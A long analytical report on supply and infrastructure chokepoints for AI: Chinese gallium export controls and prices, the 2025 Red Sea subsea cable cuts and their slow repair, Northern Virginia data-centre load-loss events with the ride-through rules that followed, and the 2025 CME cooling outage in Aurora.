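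In *The U.S.-China Trade Truce Has Not Solved the Gallium Problem*, a May 2026 analysis for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Hart and Funaiole attribute China's position largely to years of industrial policy that pushed competitors out. Kazakhstan, Hungary and Germany had stopped producing primary gallium by 2016, and by 2025 the only producers left outside China were Japan and Russia, which made about 9 tonnes between them. Schnebele estimates that Chinese plants could make 1,600 tonnes a year, about 700 more than they do. Anyone who builds a plant elsewhere has to consider how prices would change if China used that capacity and exported freely.

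### Where AI hardware uses gallium

The processors and memory in an accelerator are silicon chips. Gallium matters to AI mainly in the equipment that powers accelerators and connects them.

A data centre receives alternating current at high voltage, while a processor needs direct current at about one volt. Power converters make the change in several steps by rapidly switching the current on and off. Gallium nitride withstands a stronger electric field than silicon, so transistors made from it can be thinner, which lowers their resistance. They also switch faster, which allows smaller coils and capacitors, so more power fits into the same rack. Nvidia's planned move to 800-volt racks will probably increase demand for gallium nitride transistors.

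Optical links carry data between servers as light. Many of the shortest links use lasers made of gallium arsenide, while longer ones mostly use indium phosphide.

A shortage would first slow the delivery of new equipment, because installed converters and lasers would keep working. Server makers could use silicon carbide converters or go back to silicon ones, which are bulkier or waste more power. Indium phosphide can replace gallium arsenide at some wavelengths, although China has also required export licences for indium phosphide since February 2025. Gallium is therefore a less serious single point of failure for AI than ASML's machines. Military radar is more exposed, and Schnebele describes many defence uses of gallium as having no effective substitute.

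### Licences, a ban and a suspension

China's licensing rules took effect in August 2023. Exporters had to name the final user, and the government at first approved most applications. On December 3, 2024, a day after the United States tightened its own controls on chip sales to China, the commerce ministry issued Announcement No. 46. Its first clause banned exports to American military users of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. The second barred, in principle, all exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States.

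Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to a trade truce in South Korea in October 2025. The White House said that China would issue general licences amounting to "the de facto removal of controls China imposed since 2023". But according to the law firm Pillsbury, China's own announcement suspended only the second clause, from November 9, 2025 to November 27, 2026. The trade publication Mining Technology pointed out that exporters still needed a licence for every foreign sale.

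Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026) reports that, three days before the suspension ran out, China extended it to January 27, 2027. Analysts cited in Alaska Native News' *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) said the two-month extension roughly matched the timing of the current truce. Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) confirms that the ban on sales to military users remains. In December 2026, an American civilian company could buy Chinese gallium if the seller got a licence, but the wider ban would return in late January unless China extended the suspension again.

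The suspension had brought little relief by May. Hart and Funaiole found that China's total exports of unwrought gallium, the basic metal, fell by 94 percent in 2025 and had not recovered. AXT, which makes gallium arsenide wafers in China, said early in 2026 that it had generally received permits for Asia and Europe but none for the United States. Shipments to Japan had only just restarted, according to *China resumes gallium exports to Japan after 4-month suspension* (Nurmamat, 2026).

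Hart and Funaiole offer four possible reasons for the delay: a backlog of applications, concern about military uses, a wish to give Chinese makers of gallium nitride an advantage, and a wish for bargaining power. A backlog became less plausible as the months passed. AXT attributed the delay to China regarding AXT's American customers as dual-use, which fits the military concern. Bargaining power is also plausible because the delay costs China little. Its net exports were 159 tonnes in 2022, worth less than $50 million at recent Chinese prices.

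### One metal, two prices

China's export controls separated its domestic gallium market from the market abroad. USGS's *Gallium* (2025) gives the Chinese price as $240 a kilogram in June 2023 and $420 in October 2024. Since then, gallium has accumulated in China, where its owners cannot easily export it. The data service Trading Economics gives a 2026 price of 1,975 yuan a kilogram, or a little under $300.

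The price of gallium outside China reached $1,850 in April 2026, more than three times its level at the start of 2025. A month later, SMM's *Ex-China High-Purity Gallium Prices Continued to Rise Sharply* (2026) reported European sales of high-purity metal at around $2,350. The Chinese news site 观察者网's *价格涨近10倍，西方折腾三年还绕不开中国* (2026), summarising a Reuters report, said September prices outside China were nine to ten times their 2023 level.

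These are spot prices. Average import values are lower, and the United States paid an average of $580 a kilogram in 2025. Some of the spot prices are for purer metal than others, but purity cannot explain a gap of more than $1,500 between the Chinese price and the price abroad, which a smuggler could keep as profit.

### The modelled cost of a full ban

In USGS's *Quantifying Potential Effects of China’s Gallium and Germanium Export Restrictions* (2024), economists estimated what the United States would lose if China stopped all its net exports of gallium to every country for a year. The calculation has five steps:

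1. Remove China's 159 tonnes of net exports from the supply outside China, and subtract any stocks that could fill part of the gap.
2. Find the new price at which supply and demand outside China balance. The economists estimated that a 1 percent price rise cuts demand by 0.53 percent and raises supply by 0.40 percent.
3. Assume that the United States loses the same share of its gallium as everyone else outside China.
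4. Take a table of what 405 groups of American industries buy from one another. Search for the pattern of output that is closest to normal but uses no more gallium than is left.
5. Subtract the higher cost of gallium from the profits of the industries that buy it.

The price of gallium rises about 2.6-fold, which cuts demand by about 40 percent (2.6^(−0.53) ≈ 0.60). US output falls by $3.1 billion, or 0.013 percent of GDP, with a range of $1.7 billion to $8.2 billion under other assumptions. Losing germanium as well raises the central estimate of the output loss to $3.4 billion.

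Only 6.1 percent of the gallium loss, about $190 million, comes from higher prices. The other $2.9 billion comes from products that companies cannot make. For example, a gallium nitride wafer for power chips is usually a silicon disc 200 millimetres across, with a coating about 5 micrometres thick. The coating contains about 0.8 grams of gallium, worth 24 cents at $300 a kilogram and $1.48 at $1,850. Chipmakers waste some gallium when they apply the coating, so the actual cost is a few times higher, but it is still small compared with the value of the hundreds of power chips on the wafer. The price increase therefore barely affects the cost of a chip, as the cost-share formula predicts. Without the gallium, however, the factory loses the sale of the whole wafer, and its customers may be unable to finish their power supplies.

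The model overestimated new supply. With a supply response of 0.40, a 2.6-fold price rise increases production outside China by about 46 percent of what those countries previously consumed. Most of that increase would have to come from idle plants in countries such as Germany and Kazakhstan. The economists warned that these plants might not be available immediately, and in 2025 they produced nothing. This shortfall, along with growing demand and hoarding, probably helps explain why actual prices rose so much more than the model predicted.

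The model also leaves out some losses that matter for AI. It covers gallium metal, compounds and wafers, but not finished devices that American companies import. Factories in Asia make many of the power supplies and optical parts in AI servers. The model's data are also from 2021 and 2022, before most of the current boom. But the actual loss in 2025 was probably far below $3.1 billion, because American companies used about 19 tonnes of gallium metal that year, slightly more than in 2024.

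A dispute over the chipmaker Nexperia in late 2025 stopped supplies of another cheap part. Nexperia, which is based in the Netherlands but owned by the Chinese company Wingtech, makes simple chips. Many cost only a few cents, and a car can contain hundreds. On September 30 the Dutch government took powers over Nexperia's decisions because it feared Wingtech was moving technology and production abroad. Days later, China blocked exports from Nexperia's plant in Dongguan, which packaged about 70 percent of its chips. Nexperia's Dutch operation then stopped sending wafers to the plant. Honda halted a factory in Mexico and cut production elsewhere in North America. China began to exempt civilian orders in November, and the Dutch government suspended its order, but Nexperia's Dutch and Chinese operations kept fighting over wafers and payments. Other companies made similar chips, but carmakers had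 to test replacements before using them, and their stocks sometimes ran out first.

### How buyers found gallium

American gallium users held about 3.4 tonnes at the end of 2025, or 65 days of normal use, almost the same as two years earlier. They did not have to run down their stocks because US imports of gallium metal rose from 11 tonnes in 2024 to 25 tonnes in 2025. But imports of gallium arsenide wafers fell by about a quarter, so some users may have had more difficulty than the figures for metal suggest.

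The gallium came mainly from Germany, Japan, Taiwan, South Korea and Slovakia, while China's share of imports fell from about 38 percent in 2022 to under 5 percent. Apart from a few tonnes in Japan, these countries produce no new gallium. They recover it from wafer and chip manufacturing scrap, much of which began as Chinese metal. Some shipments may also have been Chinese gallium attributed to another country. One American company reported in July 2025 that Chinese suppliers were labelling gallium as other materials and sending it through third countries.

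Recycling makes the supply of new gallium last longer but cannot replace it. Suppose half of the gallium that enters a factory becomes scrap, and a recycler recovers all of it. Each new kilogram then supports a total of 2 kilograms of use (1 + ½ + ¼ + …). If new metal stops arriving, the amount in circulation halves with each cycle. Neo Performance Materials, the main North American supplier, has already said that a scrap shortage was limiting its growth.

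Old electronics would be a more independent source, but American recyclers recovered no gallium from them in 2025. The recycling company Metallium plans to start recovering it in Texas, and Argus Media reports that the commodity trader Glencore will supply the company with 2,400 tonnes of electronic waste a year. The US government is also setting up a $12 billion mineral stockpile called Project Vault, but Hart and Funaiole warn that buying large amounts during a shortage could worsen the shortage. Unlike liquid helium, gallium does not boil away in storage, so the government could have stockpiled several years' supply before 2023 for a few tens of millions of dollars.

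### New plants outside China

Companies have announced several plants that would produce new gallium. Most of these plans date from 2025, so some may have fallen behind schedule.

| Project | Gallium per year | Planned timing |
|---|---|---|
| Eurasian Resources Group, Kazakhstan | 15 tonnes | Start in second half of 2026 |
| Alcoa and Sojitz, Western Australia | 100 tonnes | First output in 2026 |
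| Metlen, Greece | 50 tonnes | Start in 2027, full output by 2028 |
| Korea Zinc, South Korea | 15.5 tonnes | 2028 |
| Rio Tinto and Indium Corporation, Quebec | 3.5 tonnes, later perhaps 40 | No firm date for the larger plant |

The research company S&P Global, cited by 观察者网, expects capacity outside China to be only about 20 tonnes at the end of 2026, which is too little to include Alcoa's 100 tonnes. S&P expects that capacity to reach 386 tonnes by 2030 if eight announced projects succeed. Reuters calculated from S&P's data that the rest of the world would still need China for about 65 percent of its gallium, the maximum share that the European Union wants to take from any one country.

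That 65 percent depends heavily on an uncertain estimate of demand. S&P's figures imply that countries outside China need about 700 tonnes a year now and will need 1,100 in 2030. The USGS model implies that they used less than 200 tonnes in 2022. If their use grew by 12 percent a year, the rate S&P expects for world demand, it would still be below 500 tonnes in 2030, and the new plants would cover most of it. The two organisations may be counting different things, but the gap is so wide that the 65 percent is only a rough guide.

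The new plants also need buyers who will stay if Chinese gallium becomes cheap again. Metlen's 50 tonnes would bring in $92 million a year at $1,850 a kilogram, but less than $15 million at the Chinese price. Long-term contracts could protect the company from such a fall, depending on how they set the price. Move the Needle's *Europe can produce gallium. Who will buy it?* (2026) reports that an American technology company has agreed to take about a quarter of the output. A Japanese chemical company will take up to 16 percent, with deliveries starting in the third quarter of 2027, according to Semiconductor Today's *Greece's METLEN signs second long-term commercial gallium supply agreement*.

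European companies have been slower to sign, although the European Investment Bank is lending €90 million towards Metlen's wider expansion. Metlen's chairman, Evangelos Mytilineos, complains in Miningmx's *Europe risks missing out on gallium boom* (2026) that European buyers have balked at paying extra for gallium from outside China. He has an interest in saying so because he has a plant to finance. But European buyers do have reasons to wait. They could save money if China relaxes its controls, and they would still benefit from the Greek plant if other customers paid to keep it open.

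## The Red Sea cable cuts of September 2025

The cases so far mainly threatened deliveries of new equipment, whereas a broken subsea cable separates users from accelerators that are still running. On September 6, 2025, four cables failed in the Red Sea, on the main route for data between Europe and Asia. Internet traffic slowed in at least ten countries, but no country lost its connection completely because operators moved traffic to other routes. Three of the four cables took five months to repair.

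### How cables carry data and how they break

A subsea cable contains glass fibres, each about as thin as a hair, inside layers of metal and plastic. Lasers at one end flash billions of times a second, and detectors at the other end read the flashes. The light fades as it travels, so amplifiers called repeaters strengthen it every 60 to 100 kilometres, using electricity that the cable carries from shore. Landing stations on the coast connect the cable to networks on land. The research firm TeleGeography counts 596 cable systems in service and estimates that they carry over 99 percent of data between continents. A few companies, including Google and Microsoft, use 74 percent of the world's international capacity.

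In deep water, the cable is about as wide as a garden hose. Near the coast, installers add steel armour and often bury it one to three metres deep, but a heavy anchor can still break it. The International Cable Protection Committee (ICPC), an industry association, counts about 200 faults a year. Mauldin (2025), in *You've Read About Submarine Cable Breaks. Now Read About the Repairs*, attributes two-thirds of them to fishing and dragged anchors. Panayamadam (2026) reports that the number of repairs stayed about the same from 2013 to 2024 while the length of cable in service grew by 77 percent, which means fewer repairs per kilometre.

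### Finding and repairing a break

Engineers on shore first work out where the cable has failed. They can send a pulse of light down a fibre and time its reflection from the break. If the light travels at speed v and the reflection returns after time t, the distance to the break is

d = v × t / 2

Light travels through glass at about 200,000 kilometres per second, so a reflection that returns after one thousandth of a second comes from 100 kilometres away. If seawater has reached the electrical conductor but the fibres are intact, engineers measure the voltage instead, and their estimate of the fault's location can be off by a kilometre or more.

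A ship then drags a hook along the seabed to catch the cable. The cable usually has too little slack to reach the surface, so the crew cuts it, lifts each end in turn and joins in a new length, fusing the fibres one by one. ITU's *Report of the Working Groups* (2026), which the United Nations telecommunications agency published with the ICPC, gives typical times for each stage:

| Stage | Typical time |
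|---|---|
| Locate the fault from shore | 1–3 days |
| Assign a ship, load spares and get permits | 3–5 days, sometimes much longer |
| Sail to the fault | 2–5 days |
| Recover the cable and remove the damaged part | Hours to several days |
| Join in new cable | 1–3 days |
| Lower the cable and bury it | 1–2 days |
| Test it | Less than a day |

These times add up to one to about three weeks. But the average wait before a ship starts work rose from less than 20 days in 2012 to more than 50 in 2024. In Britain, which approves repair ships in advance, the wait is about eight days.

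The ITU and TeleGeography both blame the increase mainly on permits. TeleGeography points out that most of the wait falls between the request for a ship and its departure, and that little of it is sailing time. A ship still busy with an earlier repair would also lengthen that period, and the cable owners who supply the data have an interest in lighter rules. Still, the difference between Britain and the world average suggests that permits matter a good deal.

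About 70 ships can repair cables, but only 20 to 25 are under contract for repairs. Many of the others lay new cables. TeleGeography's *It’s Going to Take $3 Billion to Ensure Submarine Cable Repair Ships* (2025) estimates that two-thirds of maintenance ships will reach the end of their service lives by 2040, and that the industry needs 20 new ones. Spare parts can also cause delays. Four companies make more than 95 percent of cables and components. Replacements have to match the original system, and custom-made parts can take over a year to arrive.

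### What failed on September 6

Two of the broken cables, SEA-ME-WE 4 and IMEWE, connect South Asia and the Middle East with Europe. The monitoring group NetBlocks placed both failures near Jeddah, Saudi Arabia, according to Fortune (2025). Kuwait reported a break in a third cable, FALCON. Three days later Doug Madory, an analyst at the network-monitoring firm Kentik, reported that a fourth cable, Europe India Gateway (EIG), was also broken.

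In AP's *Commercial Shipping Likely Cut Red Sea Cables That Disrupted Internet Access* (2025), Madory says India, Pakistan and the United Arab Emirates were among the countries affected. Each internet provider lost part of its international capacity. The ICPC's early analysis pointed to commercial shipping, and Madory's working assumption was that one ship had dragged its anchor across all four cables. Yemen's Houthi movement, which had been attacking ships in the Red Sea, denied involvement.

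Microsoft warned customers of its Azure cloud that traffic through the Middle East might be slower from 05:45 UTC. Barton (2025), in *Microsoft Says Azure Service Fine After Red Sea Cables Cut*, reports that the company no longer detected any problems later the same day. According to a later notice, copied by the outage tracker IsDown (2025), Microsoft had rerouted the traffic without interrupting it but still expected some of it to be slower until the cables were repaired. The delay arose because the rerouted data had farther to travel.

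### Why the repairs took five months

Mauldin (2026) reports in *Navigating Hostile Waters* that three of the cables took five months to repair, which would put their return in early February 2026. The fourth was still out of service in mid-March.

Mauldin lists the cuts among the problems of the southern Red Sea off Yemen, several hundred kilometres from Jeddah. The industry blog *Subsea Cable Updates For Africa In 2026* (2026) reported in January that all four cables were still down and that talks with the Houthis about sparing repair ships from missile attacks had collapsed. Ships working off Jeddah would have had less need for a Houthi promise of safety, so the long delay suggests that at least some of the breaks were probably farther south than first reported.

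A similar accident in China shows how much access matters. In February 2023 a container ship's anchor cut four cables near Shantou. The water was too shallow for cable ships, but the repair company found a suitable barge within hours, and all four cables were working again within three weeks.

Three cables cut in the Red Sea in early 2024 took six months to repair. The Houthis had damaged a ship, which dragged its anchor for two weeks before sinking. Yemen's internationally recognised government allowed repairs to two of the cables but at first refused a permit for the third, AAE-1, because of a dispute with one of the cable's owners, according to Insurance Journal (2024). But a break in the PEACE cable in the Red Sea in March 2025 took only about three weeks to fix, according to Gulf News.

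### Fifteen cables through one strait

Fifteen cables pass through Bab el-Mandeb, the strait at the southern end of the Red Sea. A company that uses three of them faces the same kind of risk as a buyer whose three suppliers all depend on one plant. If each cable has a 1 percent chance of failing in a given month, the chance of losing all three that month is one in a million when failures are independent, but 1 percent when the cables can only fail together, such as when one anchor cuts them all.

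Real cables fall somewhere between these extremes. Let p be each cable's chance of failing, and let β be the share of that risk that comes from events that cut all three at once. Then

P(all three fail) ≈ β × p + ((1 − β) × p)³

If only a tenth of the risk is shared, the first term is 0.1 × 0.01, or one in a thousand. That is a thousand times what the chance would be if the cables failed independently, so a small shared risk matters more than the number of cables.

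The 1 percent figure is below the average fault rate. Two hundred faults a year among 596 systems is about one per system every three years, or nearly 3 percent a month. Cables in the Red Sea also seem to share a substantial part of their risk. Ships' anchors cut three cables there in 2012, three in 2024 and probably four in 2025. EIG was one of them each time, so a customer who used it as a backup for one of the other broken cables lost both.

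Slow repairs make simultaneous outages more likely even when failures are independent, because a second and third cable have more time to fail before the first is repaired. If three cables each have a 1 percent monthly failure rate and repairs take 20 days, each cable is out of service about 0.67 percent of the time. With five-month repairs, each is out about 5 percent of the time, or 7.5 times as much. The chance that all three are out at once is then about 420 times as high (7.5³).

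A company that buys connections from two providers may unknowingly be using one cable, or two that land in the same place. SEA-ME-WE 4, IMEWE and FALCON, for example, all land at Jeddah, according to Developing Telecoms. Ponraj explains in *Anchors Aweigh, Networks Down* that ordinary measurements show the delay between two points on the internet but often cannot identify the cable between them.

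Cables on separate routes can still depend on the same repair ships. Nikolich and Gallo (2026) warn in *Who Repairs the Internet in Wartime?* that several faults at once can use up the spare capacity on other cables and leave damaged cables waiting for repair ships. Five of Vietnam's international cables failed within a short period in early 2023, and full service took nine months to return.

Repair can also become a chokepoint. Three companies maintain cables in the waters around Japan, South Korea and China, and one of them is a Shanghai firm whose majority owner is part of a Chinese state telecoms group. In a conflict over Taiwan, China could delay repairs by keeping that firm's ships in port.

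### Which AI work depends on the cables

Training a model on one campus barely uses subsea cables. The accelerators exchange data over short links inside and between buildings, and the training data is usually already stored on site. The September cuts could have slowed the delivery of new data or the work of engineers connecting from abroad, but not the training computation.

Queries answered in another country cross the cables. A text question and its answer contain little data, so the main effect of a cut is delay. If the new route is 10,000 kilometres longer each way, the round trip takes an extra tenth of a second. Someone waiting several seconds for a chatbot's answer would hardly notice. But an AI agent that contacts a distant server 200 times, waiting for each reply, would take 20 seconds longer. If the remaining cables are full, congestion adds further delays and some requests fail.

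The loss of capacity affects large transfers more. Moving a petabyte (a million gigabytes) of training data takes about 22 hours at 100 gigabits per second, and about 44 at half that speed.

Training spread across several regions is the most sensitive to lost cable capacity, because the sites must repeatedly exchange model updates. For a model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, a full exchange is 2 terabytes in each direction. That takes 16 seconds on a one-terabit-per-second link and 32 seconds if half the capacity is lost. A training step may last only a few seconds, so a full exchange after every step would leave the accelerators idle most of the time. Some methods exchange updates only once every few hundred steps and could tolerate a slower link. Developers can also avoid subsea cables by linking sites over land within one country.

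Microsoft's notices covered all Azure traffic on the affected routes and did not single out AI, so the effect on AI services is unknown. The best protection for ordinary queries is probably a copy of the model in a data centre on the user's side of the break.

### The Gulf conflict of 2026

The war with Iran also raised fears for the cables through the Strait of Hormuz. Because of long-standing difficulties with Iran, cable owners had laid all of them in Omani waters, where they run close together. According to the summary of Cochrane (2026), in *Dallo stretto di Hormuz dipende anche internet*, cables in the Persian Gulf carry a third of the world's online traffic, but the article itself gives a figure of about 30 percent for the route through Egypt and the Red Sea. Mauldin points out that the cables between Europe and Asia stay at least about 1,450 kilometres from Hormuz. Cuts in the strait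 would mainly affect the Gulf states.

Cochrane wrote in late May that no cable in the strait had been damaged. In October a senior officer of Iran's Revolutionary Guards threatened to retaliate against the Hormuz cables if anyone struck Iranian infrastructure, according to EconoTimes' *Hormuz Cable Warning Puts Satellite Backup in Focus* (2026). The article mentions no cuts. Two weeks later, Ynet's *Iran-linked ships spotted hovering over subsea internet cables after threats, report says* (2026) described at least four vessels that had slowed, circled and switched off their tracking systems near cables. Three were tankers under US sanctions. Such tankers often switch off tracking to hide their cargoes, so the report is weak evidence of preparations for sabotage.

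The conflict made repairs less reliable. The company responsible for cable repairs in the Gulf had five ships in March, but only one was inside the Gulf. With the strait closed, that ship would have had to handle every fault there. A repair ship also has to stay still for a day or more while its crew completes each joint, which makes it an easy target.

By March the problems in the Red Sea had also put several new cables on hold, including 2Africa and SEA-ME-WE 6. The owners of SEA-ME-WE 6 had hoped to avoid the Red Sea by going through the Gulf to Bahrain and then overland across Saudi Arabia, but the war appears to have delayed that plan too. Nordic research networks are planning a more distant alternative, Polar Connect, a 10,000-kilometre cable from Sweden across the Arctic to Japan and North America. Its route passes close to Svalbard, where Russian submersibles rehearsed an attack on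 cables in spring 2026, according to Nikolich and Gallo.

### Satellites and overland routes

Satellites can replace only a small part of a cable's capacity. Meta designed the main sections of 2Africa to carry up to 180 terabits per second. A V2 Mini, the main type of satellite in SpaceX's Starlink network in 2025, can send about 0.1 terabits per second to the ground. Matching the cable would take about 1,800 of them working at full capacity, and only a small part of the network is above any one country at a time. SpaceX designed its next version to send about ten times as much, so matching the cable would still take about 180 satellites. TeleGeography estimates that sending data by satellite costs 2,800 times as much as sending it by cable.

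Satellites are still useful for emergency services, payments and other essential traffic. They could also carry many text queries to an AI model, since these need little data, but not large training datasets.

Overland cables are a much better substitute where they exist. A land cable with 144 fibres, or 72 pairs, could carry about 1,440 terabits per second at 20 terabits per pair, eight times the capacity of 2Africa. But operators can use only the fibres that already have transmission equipment, and installing more equipment takes time. Bahrain, Kuwait and Qatar all have land connections to Saudi Arabia, and Kuwait has another to Iraq. Mauldin doubts they could carry all the traffic from the Gulf's subsea cables. The United Arab Emirates is less exposed because most of its subsea cables land at Fujairah, outside the Strait of Hormuz. Saudi Arabia gets most of its international capacity from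 cables on its Red Sea coast, so traffic that its neighbours send overland to avoid a break in the Gulf may still depend on the Red Sea cables.

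## Power and cooling failures at data centres

A power or cooling failure can stop accelerators within minutes, whereas a broken subsea cable leaves them running. Data centres therefore keep batteries, diesel generators and spare cooling equipment. In Northern Virginia in July 2024, the backup power worked, but so many data centres switched to it at once that they disturbed the grid. In November 2025, a cooling failure at a data centre in Aurora, Illinois, forced the exchange operator CME to halt its markets for more than 10 hours.

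### Six voltage dips in 82 seconds

Northern Virginia has the world's largest cluster of data centres. At about 7 p.m. on July 10, 2024, a lightning arrester, which protects equipment from power surges, failed on a 230-kilovolt line there and caused a short circuit. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes reliability standards for the grid, investigated the aftermath.

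When a line short-circuits, circuit breakers at both ends disconnect it. Most short circuits are brief, because lightning or a falling branch causes them, so the breakers soon reconnect the line automatically in case the problem has gone. This fault was permanent. Each attempt to reconnect caused another short circuit, and the voltage in the area fell to between 25 and 40 percent of normal. NERC's *Incident Review* gives the times:

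| Dip | Seconds after the first | Cause | Length in milliseconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Arrester fails | 42 |
| 2 | 0.5 | Both ends reconnect | 66 |
| 3 | 15.9 | One end reconnects | 58 |
| 4 | 21.3 | Other end reconnects | 50 |
| 5 | 76.2 | One end reconnects | 66 |
| 6 | 81.7 | Other end reconnects | 59 |

Data centres protect their computers from such dips with an uninterruptible power supply (UPS), which switches to batteries almost instantly. The batteries last only long enough to cover a short disturbance or to supply power until a diesel generator starts. Most battery systems return to the grid automatically once the voltage recovers. Another design uses a spinning flywheel to supply power while a diesel engine starts, and staff usually have to switch it back to the grid by hand.

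Some operators also set their controls to move a site to backup power after a certain number of dips within a certain time, typically three in one minute. The site then stays on backup power until someone reconnects it to the grid manually. This is a reasonable precaution for a single building, since repeated dips may mean that the grid is about to fail.

In July 2024, about 1,260 megawatts of data-centre demand left the grid at the third voltage dip, 16 seconds after the first, and stayed off for hours. The total loss was about 1,500 megawatts, all of it from data centres. NERC doesn't give the number of sites, but Reuters later put it at about 60, which would be an average of 25 megawatts each. If the utility had set the line to reconnect only once, the sites would have registered only two dips, and most of the lost demand would probably have stayed connected.

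The grid suddenly had more generation than it needed, which sped up the generators and raised the frequency of the alternating current from about 60 hertz to 60.047. The frequency took about four minutes to settle. Voltage rose to 7 percent above normal because less power was flowing through the lines. Operators lowered it by disconnecting capacitor banks, which support voltage when lines are heavily loaded. NERC concluded that neither change was large enough to threaten the grid. The lost demand could have caused further trouble if it had all returned at once, because operators would have needed 1,500 megawatts of generation at short notice.

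### Sensible settings that act together

The data centres' own protection systems, not utility equipment, disconnected them from the grid that evening, and for each site this protection worked. A single 25-megawatt site switching to its generators makes no difference to a grid of this size. The danger arose because dozens of sites had similar settings and responded to the same dips.

Shalin Savalia, who designs power systems at Amazon Web Services, explains in POWER Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again* how the settings came to match. Engineers chose cautious settings because switching to a battery costs a data centre almost nothing, while losing a rack of servers is very expensive. Companies then copied the designs from campus to campus. The sites came to share a way of responding to trouble, which is a common dependency even without a common supplier. A company with copies of its service in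 five Virginian data centres, owned by five landlords, could find all five on diesel at once.

Engineers disagree somewhat about what is to blame. Emanuel Bernabeu of PJM, which runs the grid in Virginia and all or part of 12 other states, says that data centres are too sensitive and disconnect too early. Savalia puts more of the blame on a lack of coordination, because nobody had matched the counting rule to the way utilities reconnect their lines. He wants data centres to drop such rules and utilities to publish their reconnection sequences. He works for one of the largest data-centre operators and writes in a personal capacity, but the timing of the dips supports his explanation.

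### A larger loss in July 2026

A similar event removed about 1,500 megawatts in February 2025. A much larger one began at 7:56 a.m. on July 22, 2026, when a conductor pulled out of its metal sleeve on another 230-kilovolt line in Northern Virginia. The apparent cause was overheating from badly tightened bolts, according to preliminary findings by Dominion, the local utility (Wharton, 2026, *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event*). The breakers again worked as designed.

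Data centres disconnected 2,970 megawatts of load from the grid within about half a minute, and another 1,099 megawatts about a minute later. *PJM, Dominion Review Large Load Transfer Event*, published on the grid operator's news site, PJM Inside Lines, attributes the second wave to high voltage caused by the first. But the second wave also came ten seconds after the last attempt to reconnect the line, so further voltage dips may have contributed.

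The two waves add up to more than the net loss of about 3,800 megawatts, perhaps because some sites had already started to return. Demand in Dominion's area fell by 22 percent, and demand across PJM by almost 4 percent. Frequency reached 60.092 hertz. PJM corrected the imbalance within nine minutes (the limit is 30), and the data centres were back on the grid within half an hour, much sooner than in 2024.

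The frequency was still some way below a dangerous level. Under NERC's standards for the eastern grid, protection systems should not disconnect power plants until frequency rises to 60.5 hertz. If frequency rises in proportion to the lost demand, as it did very roughly in these two events, reaching that level would take a loss of more than 20,000 megawatts. PJM now serves about 10,000 megawatts of large computing sites and expects up to 30,000 more by 2030. Voltage is the more immediate problem, because it rises most around the sites that have just disconnected and can cause neighbouring sites to disconnect too.

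These events probably did not disrupt AI services, since the sites kept running on their own power. A future loss could disrupt them if it damaged equipment or caused a wider blackout, which would leave hundreds of sites on diesel for longer than their owners had planned.

### Rules for staying connected

The proposed remedy is ride-through, which means staying connected to the grid during a brief disturbance. Until 2026, American data centres mostly had no legal duty to do this, because NERC's standards applied to utilities and power plants, not to their customers.

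On May 4, 2026, NERC issued its most serious kind of alert. It was only the third such alert in NERC's history, according to Climate Solutions Law's *Proposed “Computational Load Entity” Criteria Posted for Comments* (2026). NERC's *Essential Action to Industry* (2026) lists seven actions for utilities and grid operators. These include collecting each site's UPS settings, studying what would happen if many sites disconnected together, installing devices that record how sites respond to faults, and testing new data centres by changing the voltage by 10 percent in each direction with the computers running. Utilities had to report on their progress by August 3, but faced no penalty if they took none of the actions.

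Texas adopted binding rules sooner, with ride-through requirements that took effect on August 1. Nationally, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) issued an order six days before the July event, *Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration* (2026), which gave NERC until December 31 to propose mandatory standards. The standards passed NERC's final ballot in October. They would cover sites of 50 megawatts or more connected at 100 kilovolts or above, according to *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption* (Walton, 2026). NERC's earlier draft started at 20 megawatts, which would have included many smaller commercial sites.

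NERC submitted its first set of proposed standards to FERC in November, according to *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (Patel, 2026). These standards deal mainly with data, modelling and connection requirements, but NERC expects to add minimum ride-through levels in 2027.

*PJM Proposes New Rules to Protect Grid Reliability as Data Center* (PJM Inside Lines, 2026) describes PJM's November 16 proposal to impose ride-through requirements on sites of 50 megawatts or more from January 16, 2027. New sites would have to comply before connecting, and existing ones would get at least a year. PJM says the rules would have reduced the effects of the July event. FERC still has to approve them.

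Some older sites will find it hard to comply. Staying connected lets a disturbance reach further into the building, and Savalia concedes that some existing equipment cannot stay connected. Some sites need only new settings, but others need design changes that take years. Wind and solar plants had the same problem in the 2010s, when their electronics disconnected them from the grid during minor faults. Voluntary guidelines came first there too, followed by mandatory standards.

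### The cooling failure in Aurora

CME Group runs some of the world's largest markets in derivatives, contracts whose value depends on the price of something else, such as oil, gold or government bonds. Its main computers are in a data centre in Aurora, about 80 kilometres from Chicago. CME sold the building to the data-centre company CyrusOne in 2016 and signed a 15-year lease for space in it.

Cooling towers remove heat by evaporating water, and operators drain them before a freeze to prevent ice damage. During cold weather in late November 2025, staff and contractors at Aurora did not follow the standard draining procedure, CyrusOne said in Energy Connects' *CME Data Center Outage Caused by Human Error, CyrusOne Says* (2025). The site never lost electrical power, but its cooling system became overloaded. According to CME, the first attempts at repair made the problem worse, and several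 chillers, the machines that cool the water, then failed.

CyrusOne first told customers about the cooling problem at CME's data centre at 4:19 a.m. local time on November 27, according to a confidential report described in Bloomberg's *CME Data Center Woes Started 12 Hours Before Markets Opened* (2025). CME announced the trading halt at 8:41 p.m., more than 16 hours later. By then the temperature inside the data centre had passed 38°C, even though it was freezing outside. The halt lasted more than 10 hours and stopped trading from Tokyo to London. CME Direct, one of the company's trading platforms, stayed offline for most of the next day.

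CME had a backup site near New York but did not move to it. *Worldwide markets roiled by data-center snafu in Chicago suburb* (Doherty, Almeida and colleagues, 2025) reports that the company expected a short outage, based on the information it had at the time. Moving an exchange takes time and carries risks, because traders have to reconnect and the backup must have an exact record of every order.

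When engineers repeatedly underestimate how long a repair will take, waiting can seem better than moving to another data centre at every step. Suppose an exchange needs three hours to move, and its engineers always expect the repair to take two more. Waiting always looks faster, but if the repair actually takes ten hours, the exchange loses seven hours more than if it had moved at once. Setting a deadline in advance, such as moving if the fault lasts one hour, prevents this but leads to some unnecessary moves.

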